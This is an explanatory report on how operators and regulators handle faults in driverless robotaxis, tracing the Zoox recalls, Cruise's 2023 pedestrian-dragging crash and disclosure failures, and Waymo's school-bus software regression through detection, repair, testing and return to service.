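# Withdrawing, repairing, testing and returning AI-controlled robots after a fault

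## How a faulty robot is taken out of service and returned

An AI-controlled robot is a machine whose software uses readings from its own sensors to decide how it moves, with no person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include delivery drones, some factory and warehouse arms, and driverless taxis (robotaxis). Large numbers of robotaxis share the street with everybody else. By September 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators.

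When an AI-controlled robot malfunctions, its operator must decide how many robots to stop, for how long, and what must change before they return to work. The response has seven steps, which can overlap: detecting the fault, containing it by stopping or restricting robots, diagnosing the cause, repairing the software, testing the repair, returning the robots to service, and monitoring them afterwards. Zoox's response to a minor crash in Las Vegas in 2025 is a good first example because the company gave the US government a dated account of what it did.

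### Zoox in Las Vegas, April 2025

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs purpose-built robotaxis and a test fleet of converted Toyota Highlanders with human drivers on board. Both use the same automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do all the driving within set conditions without a human driver.

On 8 April an empty Zoox robotaxi met a passenger car that was moving towards its lane from the side. Quartz quoted the company's public account: the robotaxi slowed and steered right in the expectation that the car would keep going, the car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Nobody was hurt. Zoox called the collision "unavoidable", which is true only of the final moments. In Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the formal filing, the company traced the crash to an earlier point, when the software made an "inaccurately confident prediction"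 that the car would enter the lane and planned a path on that basis. (The two accounts also differ about the car. In the public one it is "quickly approaching"; the filing concerns cars that creep out of driveways and then halt.)

The crash made the fault easy to detect, and Zoox contained it by pausing driverless operation everywhere. Two days later, Zoox concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault arose only above 40 mph. It restarted driverless service in areas with lower top speeds, excluding the faster Las Vegas routes. It did not confirm the root cause until 11 April, so some robotaxis returned to service with the faulty software still installed and the diagnosis unfinished. Zoox relied on the speed restriction to prevent the fault, and the evidence for that restriction was its own. It reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal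 vehicle-safety regulator, on 13 April, three days after the partial restart.

Zoox had a software update by 11 April and tested it in simulation and on the converted cars with drivers. On 15 April the update passed what Zoox calls its safety clearance process. By 17 April, nine days after the crash, every vehicle on public roads had the update and full service had resumed. Zoox did not say how many simulated encounters or test miles the clearance was based on, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

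Three weeks later Zoox paused its driverless fleet again. In San Francisco a person on an e-scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, though it did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle when it was stationary or moving slower than half a metre per second. The affected software dated back to August 2024. A third defect made vehicles cross lane lines needlessly near intersections. It was present in software from March 2025 onwards, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Going by those dates, the version that Zoox cleared in April had two more defects that led to recalls later that year. The clearance may well have been sound for the case of the car creeping out of a driveway, but it did not show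 that the rest of the software was free of defects.

The lane-crossing defect also shows why the last step, watching the fleet, deserves as much attention as the others. Zoox found the defect without a collision. After one bad right turn in August 2025, it searched its field data and by early December had found 62 needless crossings. These had several causes, including vehicles that the software had wrongly labelled as double-parked. An update in November addressed some of the causes, and another in December addressed more. The chronology mentions no fleet pause.

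### Four forms of withdrawal

The mildest response is to stop one machine. A robot that cannot safely continue should put itself into a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A person can also stop it remotely. California's 2026 rules require that remote assistants, who advise a vehicle while it still controls its own movement, be able to immobilise it. But a stopped car can itself be a hazard. According to the California State Assembly briefing, when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, companies must now report how many minutes it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it was on rail tracks, and whether other cars of the same make got stuck at the same time.

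Pausing a whole fleet makes sense because the vehicles run the same software. Unlike a worn brake pad, a software fault that causes a bad prediction in one car may be present in all of them. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, took a partial step in August 2023 when it agreed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its fleet. Halving a fleet roughly halves the public's exposure to the defect, but each car that stays on the road is as dangerous as before.

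An operator can instead narrow a robot's operational design domain, which is the places, roads, weather and times in which it is approved to work. Zoox's 40 mph limit was one such restriction. Zoox also restricted its robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in June 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the company first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires as an interim remedy (a temporary measure until the final correction is ready), then released new software on 15 July. Narrowing the domain keeps most of a service running, but it depends on diagnosing the fault correctly. If the Las Vegas fault had also occurred at 35 mph, the limit would not have protected people on slower streets.

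Regulators can impose such limits too. Until April 2026 California could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Its new rules let the DMV limit the number of vehicles, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a test driver on board again. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists limits on speed and weather. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the deficiency. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Its cars kept operating on surface streets, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

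Losing a permit is the severest form, and the hardest to reverse. A suspension leaves open a return once the regulator is satisfied; a revocation ends the permission. Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer then testing in California, felt the difference between repairing software and recovering permission to use it. After a crash in October 2021 it corrected its code the same evening. The DMV suspended its driverless testing permit, as The Robot Report noted, and on the California State Assembly account the company could drive again only by late 2022, with a safety driver in the car. (The briefing calls the suspension a revocation, a looseness that is common in reports of these cases.)

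### Conventional fault handling and what it misses

Engineers handle robot faults with methods used for decades on other machinery. In failure-mode analysis, a team lists how each part of a design could fail and what would follow, then ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and the chance of noticing them in time. Redundancy means fitting a spare. If two units fail independently, each in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. This calculation no longer holds if a single cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can disable both units, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A watchdog timer is a counter that the software must keep resetting; if the program hangs, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. An emergency stop halts the machine's motion, typically by cutting power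 to the motors or applying brakes.

Most of this assumes that something has broken and that there is a safe state to fall back on. Pony.ai's crash casts doubt on the second assumption. Computers store many numbers to a limited precision, so two calculations of the same position can differ in the last digits. During a test run in Fremont, a diagnostic check treated a trivial rounding difference as a real mismatch in the vehicle's location and shut the ADS down. Less than two and a half seconds later, according to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. The vehicle's position data was correct, and the safeguard itself caused the accident. Switching off is usually safe for an arm bolted to a factory floor but can be dangerous for a moving car.

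The Las Vegas crash undermines the first assumption. In Zoox's account, the system detected the other car, predicted its movement, and planned and followed a path, but the prediction was wrong. Nothing in the account points to a dead sensor, a frozen program or a failed brake. A watchdog timer would have found the program running on schedule. The usual kind of redundancy, a second computer running the same software, would have produced the same answer. A check that intervenes when the software is unsure would probably not have intervened either, because the problem was misplaced confidence. Failure-mode analysis can list "wrong prediction" as an entry, but it is hard to know which of countless traffic scenes will produce one.

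Car engineers treat hazards that arise without a malfunction as a separate field, called the safety of the intended functionality, while functional safety covers malfunctions. The field matters more as robots rely on learned software. Developers commonly train prediction models on recorded traffic instead of writing the rules by hand, and a trained model has no single faulty line. Pony.ai could rewrite the lines of code that mishandled the rounding error, but an engineer who retrains a model to predict hesitant drivers may also change its predictions for bold ones, and so introduce a regression, a fault in behaviour that worked before.

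A different kind of safeguard can still help. Zoox runs a separate system alongside its driving software to detect impacts and alert remote staff. Such a system can detect a collision that the driving software failed to foresee. It works only after contact, so it can't prevent the first injury, though it may prevent a second.

### What a recall does

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA then buys vehicles from dealers and tests them, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If a maker finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the law requires a recall, in which the maker notifies NHTSA and provides a free remedy.

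The notice is commonly called a "Part 573" report, after the regulation that governs it, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). A manufacturer has five working days to file, counted from the decision that a defect is safety-related rather than from the crash. Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can make that decision. The report must identify the affected vehicles, describe the defect and its risk, list the events that led to the decision, and set out the remedy. The rules were plainly written for physical parts, and include instructions for altering recalled tyres within 24 hours of receipt so that nobody can reuse them. In its April filing, Zoox entered "Not Applicable" for the part number and for any warning a driver might notice.

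People tend to picture all recalls as working like the one for tyres. The Las Vegas radio station X107.5's *Zoox pulls 270 self driving taxis off roads after software glitch* (2025) is a typical headline, and it merges two events. Zoox stopped its driverless vehicles on 8 April, by its own choice. The recall came after they had all returned. Its safety committee held its final meeting on the matter on 23 April, and *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025), a public copy of the recall data, gives 25 April as the date NHTSA received the report. By then the 270 vehicles had been running the new software for over a week. The same order recurs across these filings:

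| Company and number of units | Event | Pause in driverless service | Update complete | Date on report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 3 | 28 October 2021 | State suspension of permit | 29 October 2021 | 3 March 2022 |
| Zoox, 270 | 8 April 2025 | 8 to 17 April, partly lifted on 10 April | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Zoox, 270 | 8 May 2025 | 8 to 21 May | 21 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Zoox, 332 | 26 August 2025 | None in the report | 19 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 |
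| Zoox, 105 | 20 June 2026 | None in the report | 15 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |

A company can also file a recall before the remedy is ready. Waymo filed one in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on the remedy. In the meantime, the California order and Waymo's own pause elsewhere kept its cars off freeways.

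Hope (2022) reported in *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software* that Pony.ai's recall of three vehicles was the first ADS recall. Pony.ai made the recall at NHTSA's request, four months after the repair. The reporting rules cover vehicles that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and Pony.ai wrote that its software never had, because it had sold nothing and tested only within California. Zoox likewise states that it owns, operates and directly controls its whole fleet, and describes its filings as voluntary. Because both companies filed anyway, it remains unclear how far NHTSA could have compelled them to do so.

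A remedy is much easier to deliver when one company owns all the vehicles. An ordinary recall depends on thousands of owners opening a letter and booking a visit to a dealer, and many never do. A robotaxi company can send new software to every vehicle it runs through a wireless connection, which is called an over-the-air update. Zoox's April recall reached a completion rate of 100 per cent, which means that every vehicle received the update but does not establish that the update cured the defect.

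NHTSA uses a recall query to examine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. In 2024 it opened one into Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive human, after a software recall meant to curb misuse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes involving vehicles that had received the remedy. When NHTSA tested the update with the driver-facing camera obscured, it found no difference in when the driver warnings began. In November 2026 it opened another recall query into Waymo's handling of stopped school buses.

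The agency aims to finish a recall query within eight months. In the eight months from 17 April to 19 December 2025, Zoox completed or released at least four software updates that dealt with safety defects. An eight-month investigation can therefore end with findings about software that no car still uses.

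## Cruise in 2023 and the manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise had a repair ready about five weeks later but never ran a driverless service again. Zoox, by contrast, returned repaired cars to the road within two weeks of its crashes in April and May 2025.

Most of the detail comes from two documents that Cruise (2024) published together: a review of the company's conduct by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired, and a root cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its analysis omits much of the software detail. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The timings below come from the car's cameras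 and sensors, so they are less open to interpretation than Exponent's judgements about what was avoidable.

### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 pm the robotaxi, built on a Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street. A human-driven Nissan Sentra was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. On the far side a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane, and paused in the Nissan's.

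The robotaxi had no trouble seeing her at this stage. One of its lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser pulses, had detected her 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the software had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. Counting from the moment the robotaxi touched her, Exponent reconstructed the sequence as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking. The robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph. |
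| 1.17 s before | She comes off the Nissan. The robotaxi is about one car length behind it, at 17.9 mph. |
| 0.78 s before | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi, at 18.4 mph, is 21.5 feet short of the point where it will hit her. |
| 0.3 s before | The software classifies her correctly for the last time. |
| 0.25 s before | The software starts to brake and steer right, from 19.1 mph. |
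| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 s after | The left front wheel runs over her and sets off the anti-lock brakes. |
| 1.78 s after | The robotaxi stops, for less than a tenth of a second. |
| 1.83 s after | It moves off again with her underneath. |
| 3.8 s after | Traction control responds to the resistance of her body. |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop. |
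| 8.8 s after | The robotaxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on, having reached 7.7 mph. |

The robotaxi sped up by 1.5 mph between the Nissan's impact with the pedestrian and its own first braking command. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. It found that neither path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, but it did not account for the collision throwing someone into the robotaxi's lane. Once the pedestrian was tumbling, the software could no longer track her reliably. The robotaxi braked at the last moment for an unidentified object and slowed by only half a mile per hour before hitting her.

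Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation. Even with the delay in the brakes, a command given 0.78 seconds before contact would have stopped the car short of her, so the software had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her to give that command. Exponent's case is stronger for human drivers. It estimates that they need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so few would have braked in time.

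### Why the robotaxi moved off again

A separate part of Cruise's software, the collision detection subsystem, selected how the car should stop after an impact. It based this on an estimate of the collision's severity, which depended partly on the type of object and partly on which side of the car had been hit. The subsystem classed this crash as a side impact, which counted as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore selected an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic to the edge of the road. If it had classed the crash as a frontal impact, it would have selected an emergency stop.

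To locate the impact, the subsystem looked up where the software had last tracked nearby objects. Just before contact, the lidars it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore put her beside the car when she was in front of it. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the dragging.

A mistake in the map contributed. The robotaxi first stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and searched for a better one. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even with the impact on the wrong side.

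Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the response. The subsystem sorted objects into two groups, large objects such as motor vehicles and everything else, and treated everything else as a vulnerable person. It had therefore already classed what the car hit as a possible human being, but the car still pulled over because the subsystem had misjudged the pedestrian's position.

There were signs after the impact that something was under the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not track or identify them. A remote assistant was connected, but Cruise told California officials that the assistant gave input only after the final stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without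 checking.

Conventional fault handling eventually stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and a monitor classified the difference as a malfunction, which made the car stop where it was. The monitor was designed to catch vehicle faults, so it was luck that it stopped the car in this case. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because its program allowed it to drive up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a safe place.

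### Stopping safely depends on knowing what happened

Cruise's cars reached a minimal risk condition by pulling over. This is the right response to a scraped door, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise had particular reason to avoid stopping in traffic. According to the California State Assembly, its fleet was halved in August 2023 after its cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine.

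The weakness was that Cruise's subsystem used the software's picture of the car's surroundings to decide whether it was safe to move, even though a collision is evidence that this picture is incomplete. Exponent's account gives no indication that the car separately checked for a person underneath it before moving.

One of the two possible mistakes is also far worse than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Moving the car then makes sense only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about one in 1,000. A position inferred from one visible leg isn't reliable enough to establish that. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any impact with a possible person until a human, or a sensor that doesn't depend on the earlier tracking, confirms that the space is clear. Cars following that rule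 would block streets more often, which had already got Cruise into trouble.

### The repair and the recalls before it

About 15 hours after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked senior managers whether to ground the fleet until they had a hotfix (a correction released outside the normal schedule) that would help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond the area right next to them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given its overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept running for about three more weeks. After the Las Vegas crash, by contrast, Zoox paused first and narrowed its restrictions later, although nobody had been hurt.

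Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes Cruise's estimate that, without the update, a crash of this kind that risked serious injury might have happened again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash by then was about 40 per cent at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent at one per 100 million. One crash is not enough to establish the rate, but one per 100 million miles looks optimistic.

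Cruise recalled 950 units in November. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) identifies the collision detection subsystem as the defective component. After some collisions, the subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should have stayed put, for example if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Cruise stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not publish how the new software determines whether to pull over, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, made the car stay still more often, or did both. The recall also did not address the software's earlier failure to anticipate that the Nissan might knock the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path.

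Cruise sent the update over the air to its test cars with human drivers. NHTSA recorded in its acknowledgement of the recall that Cruise's driverless cars were to receive the update before returning to service. Those cars were already off the road when Cruise filed the recall, and they stayed off.

Cruise had repaired its driving software through recalls before, and those repairs were quicker. In 2022 it recalled 80 vehicles after a crash in which a robotaxi turning left misjudged the path of an oncoming car. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus because the software had mispredicted how the jointed vehicle would move. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the bus collision, all the affected vehicles had an update by 25 March, two days after the crash, and the company determined that the scenario would not recur. The recall of 300 units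 followed in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 3 April.

In both cases the fault was a wrong prediction about another vehicle, and a collision showed engineers which situation to correct. The defect behind the dragging was harder to find this way because the software that chooses a manoeuvre after a collision runs only after a collision or a false detection of one. Millions of miles of ordinary driving may barely test it, so Cruise's fleet could provide far more useful data on buses and left turns than on how to respond when a person is under the car.

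Faults that appeared as a pattern also took longer to fix. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden hard braking, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on that defect. Cruise recalled 1,194 units for it in August 2024, 20 months later. In October 2023, NHTSA began looking into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It had two crash reports from the company and found two other incidents through public reports, in which cars encroached on people in crosswalks.

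### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's leaders learned of the dragging within hours. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. Managers discussed this in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had the information by the time Cruise briefed NHTSA and the California DMV later that morning.

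Nobody told either agency in words about the car's second movement. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole event, then wait for questions. Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. According to at least two participants in the NHTSA meeting, he paused it after the first impact and never restarted it. In a meeting to prepare for that briefing, a company lawyer had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

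How much of the video the DMV saw remains in dispute. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood played all of it. The DMV says that the footage ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not establish which account is right. A meeting that afternoon with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments suggests how the DMV might have reacted to a clear showing. The video played properly, officials asked to see it again several times, and one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, which Cruise confirmed.

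NHTSA requires crash reports to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left much of this work to a paralegal, with little oversight from its lawyers. The report it filed on 3 October and the update a week later also left out the dragging, and only the third report, on 3 November, mentioned it. For hours after its leaders knew this was untrue, Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

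The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found no proof that anyone set out to mislead the regulators. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon. But Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the regulators, and it heard accounts that people at Cruise were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports. Quinn Emanuel's mild verdict became harder to accept in full in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

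Communication problems within Cruise also slowed the diagnosis. The full video was ready at 2:14 am, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. Cruise took more than a week to interview the remote assistants, one of whom recalled seeing and hearing bumps.

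### Suspension and the fleet-wide pause

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* (Dnistran, 2023) quotes the DMV's finding that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". The order had two legal grounds. The first was that the cars might be unable to respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian. The second was that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which the DMV treated as a danger to the public in its own right because it made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

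Disclosure is part of safety because the operator holds the sensor logs and the source code. If the operator leaves out part of what happened in a crash, the regulator may approve a repair for the wrong defect or see no need for a repair. If the DMV had kept thinking that the robotaxi simply braked and stopped, it would have had no reason to ask about the collision detection subsystem.

The suspension applied only in California, where Cruise could still test with human drivers. Within three days the company had paused driverless operations in all its other markets. It told NHTSA that no new incident had prompted the decision and that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Stanford CIS objected to that phrase because it implies that Cruise had once earned trust and blurs the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy.

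Changing the collision detection subsystem could help Cruise meet only some of the DMV's conditions for reinstatement. Cruise had to supply a root cause analysis, describe its changes and demonstrate how it had tested them, and the new software and Exponent's report could help with those requirements. It also had to explain why it had not shared complete footage at the start, and what it had changed so that regulators would get full data in future.

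On the day after the crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding its fleet. Two weeks later, officials were angrily accusing the company of misleading them. Candour alone might not have saved Cruise's permit, because the department would have been concerned about pedestrians even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning. Prompt disclosure and an immediate pause might have led to another negotiated restriction, like the halving of the fleet in August. Without such an agreement, the DMV could at that time only suspend the permit, revoke it or do nothing.

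### A return with human drivers, then closure

Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and it laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also faced a case before California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, over what it had told the commission. It offered $75,000 to settle.

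Cruise began its return to the road in Phoenix in spring 2024, with employees driving the cars by hand. On 14 May, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the company restarted supervised operations, in which the repaired software drove on public roads and a person behind the wheel could take over. This stage produced little evidence about the repair, since the defect appeared only after a rare kind of collision. The hard-braking recall that August applied to the software versions from before the restart.

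Cruise never got back its California permit to operate without a human driver. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. (The California State Assembly dates the announcement to October.) GM had been losing heavily on Cruise before the suspension. Dnistran reported losses of $723 million in a single quarter of 2023 and roughly $5 billion since 2018. The loss of trust therefore does not fully explain the closure, although it left GM paying for more than a year of work without carrying passengers in driverless cars. GM kept some of the technology for Super Cruise, the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars.

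## Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Waymo repaired a fault in how its robotaxis responded to school buses. Unlike Cruise, it kept its driverless service running during the repair, and its robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses afterwards. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair was adequate. Neither Waymo nor the school districts have reported an injury from these incidents.

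When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children out of the driver's blind spot. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that all 50 states require other vehicles to stop. Children often cross the road in front of the bus, so a car that moves off early can hit a child who was hidden behind it.

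### How an old rule came to override the stop

Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed to recall 3,067 units. The fault was a regression, meaning that a software change broke behaviour that had worked before. It arose from two parts of the software that each made sense alone.

One part was a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. The rule is useful on most streets, because a robotaxi that blocks a city bus as it pulls out should move. It had been in the software for some time without causing trouble around school buses. A bus that is loading children isn't about to leave, so a car waiting nearby isn't blocking it.

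The other part was the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed this method in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new method, the ADS sometimes concluded that a waiting car was impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle. The old rule then applied, and it took precedence over staying stopped:

| Step | Before the August release | After it, in some encounters |
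|---|---|---|
| The car meets a school bus with its stop arm out | It slows or stops | It slows or stops |
| The software predicts what the bus will do | The car is not in the way | The car may be in the way |
| The rule about priority vehicles | Does not apply | Applies, and overrides staying stopped |
| Result | The car waits for the arm to fold back | The car drives past the bus |

Waymo did not say what the new method got wrong. The method may have classified a bus about to finish loading as one already pulling away, but this is a guess. Either a correct prediction or a correct order of precedence would have kept the car stopped. The order of precedence was already wrong before August, but it did no harm then, only because the earlier predictions never brought the two rules into conflict.

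Testing each part separately can miss faults of this kind. Engineers could have shown that the new method predicted traffic well on average, that the cars made room for city buses, and that they stopped for school buses, and still not have found out what happened when all three interacted. A program with 100 such rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and whether a given pair does conflict depends on the predictions those rules receive.

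Waymo changed the cars' priorities so that making room for other vehicles no longer came before staying stopped for a school bus. This was a better repair than adjusting the predictions alone, because it should still work after the next change to the prediction method. The same update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe, suggesting that its engineers had found more than one problem.

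Waymo reported no collisions from the defect and said the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but a child who steps out from behind a large vehicle may be too close for any car to stop in time. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Her injuries were minor, and no school bus appears to have been involved. Waymo said the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, as quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

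### Who noticed the fault, and when

Waymo's own monitoring and outside observers picked up the fault at almost the same time.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it with the arm out | Waymo's field monitoring |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a school bus in Atlanta | Media report |
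| 25 September | First of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect | Citation |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events and identify the cause | Waymo's analysis |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens preliminary evaluation PE25013 | Media report on Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a hotfix | Waymo's analysis |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages | |
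| 20 November | The Austin school district writes to Waymo about 19 violations | Bus cameras |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | Waymo's review, including how often human drivers pass buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 | |

Waymo later concluded that the 5 mph event was the first known case of the defect. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street and stopped at first. It then steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students who were getting off. Neither document links the two events. If they are the same incident, Waymo and NHTSA disagree about whether the car stopped.

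Waymo's engineers traced the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software within about a month, an important success for the company's monitoring. It is less clear how much outside pressure contributed. An Atlanta television station had aired its video in September, and NHTSA opened its evaluation while the engineers were investigating.

The citations from Austin took more steps to produce. Every bus in the district has cameras that detect likely violations and send the footage to BusPatrol, which runs the system. BusPatrol's staff filter the clips, the school district's police decide whether each one shows an offence, and the citation goes by post to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This process produces evidence that Waymo does not control, but it can miss violations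 at any stage, and a district without cameras may record almost none. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation.

Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 18 days later. Installing software in stages limits the effect of a new regression, since a bad update reaches only a few cars before somebody notices, but it also leaves the old fault in the remaining cars for longer. Waymo's chronology mentions no pause or restriction during those 56 days. Zoox stopped its driverless cars after the crash in Las Vegas and updated all of them in nine days. Waymo wrote that it had validated the hotfix successfully, but gave no figures.

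### Violations after the update

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that it had updates in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November the district had counted five more violations. The rollout began on 5 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software, and the violations do not show that the update failed.

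Later incidents are harder to explain that way. CBS News reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Other reports from those weeks give totals one or two lower. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the video from 19 December, in which an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo car that slows down but does not stop completely. The total in Atlanta rose from six in early December to nine by late January.

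The Austin school district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, or roughly three every two weeks. It counted five more by 12 January, in about four and a half weeks of school excluding holidays, or a little over one a week. The update did not fully fix the problem, since violations continued. Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, which may be true, but the numbers are too small to distinguish a moderate improvement from chance.

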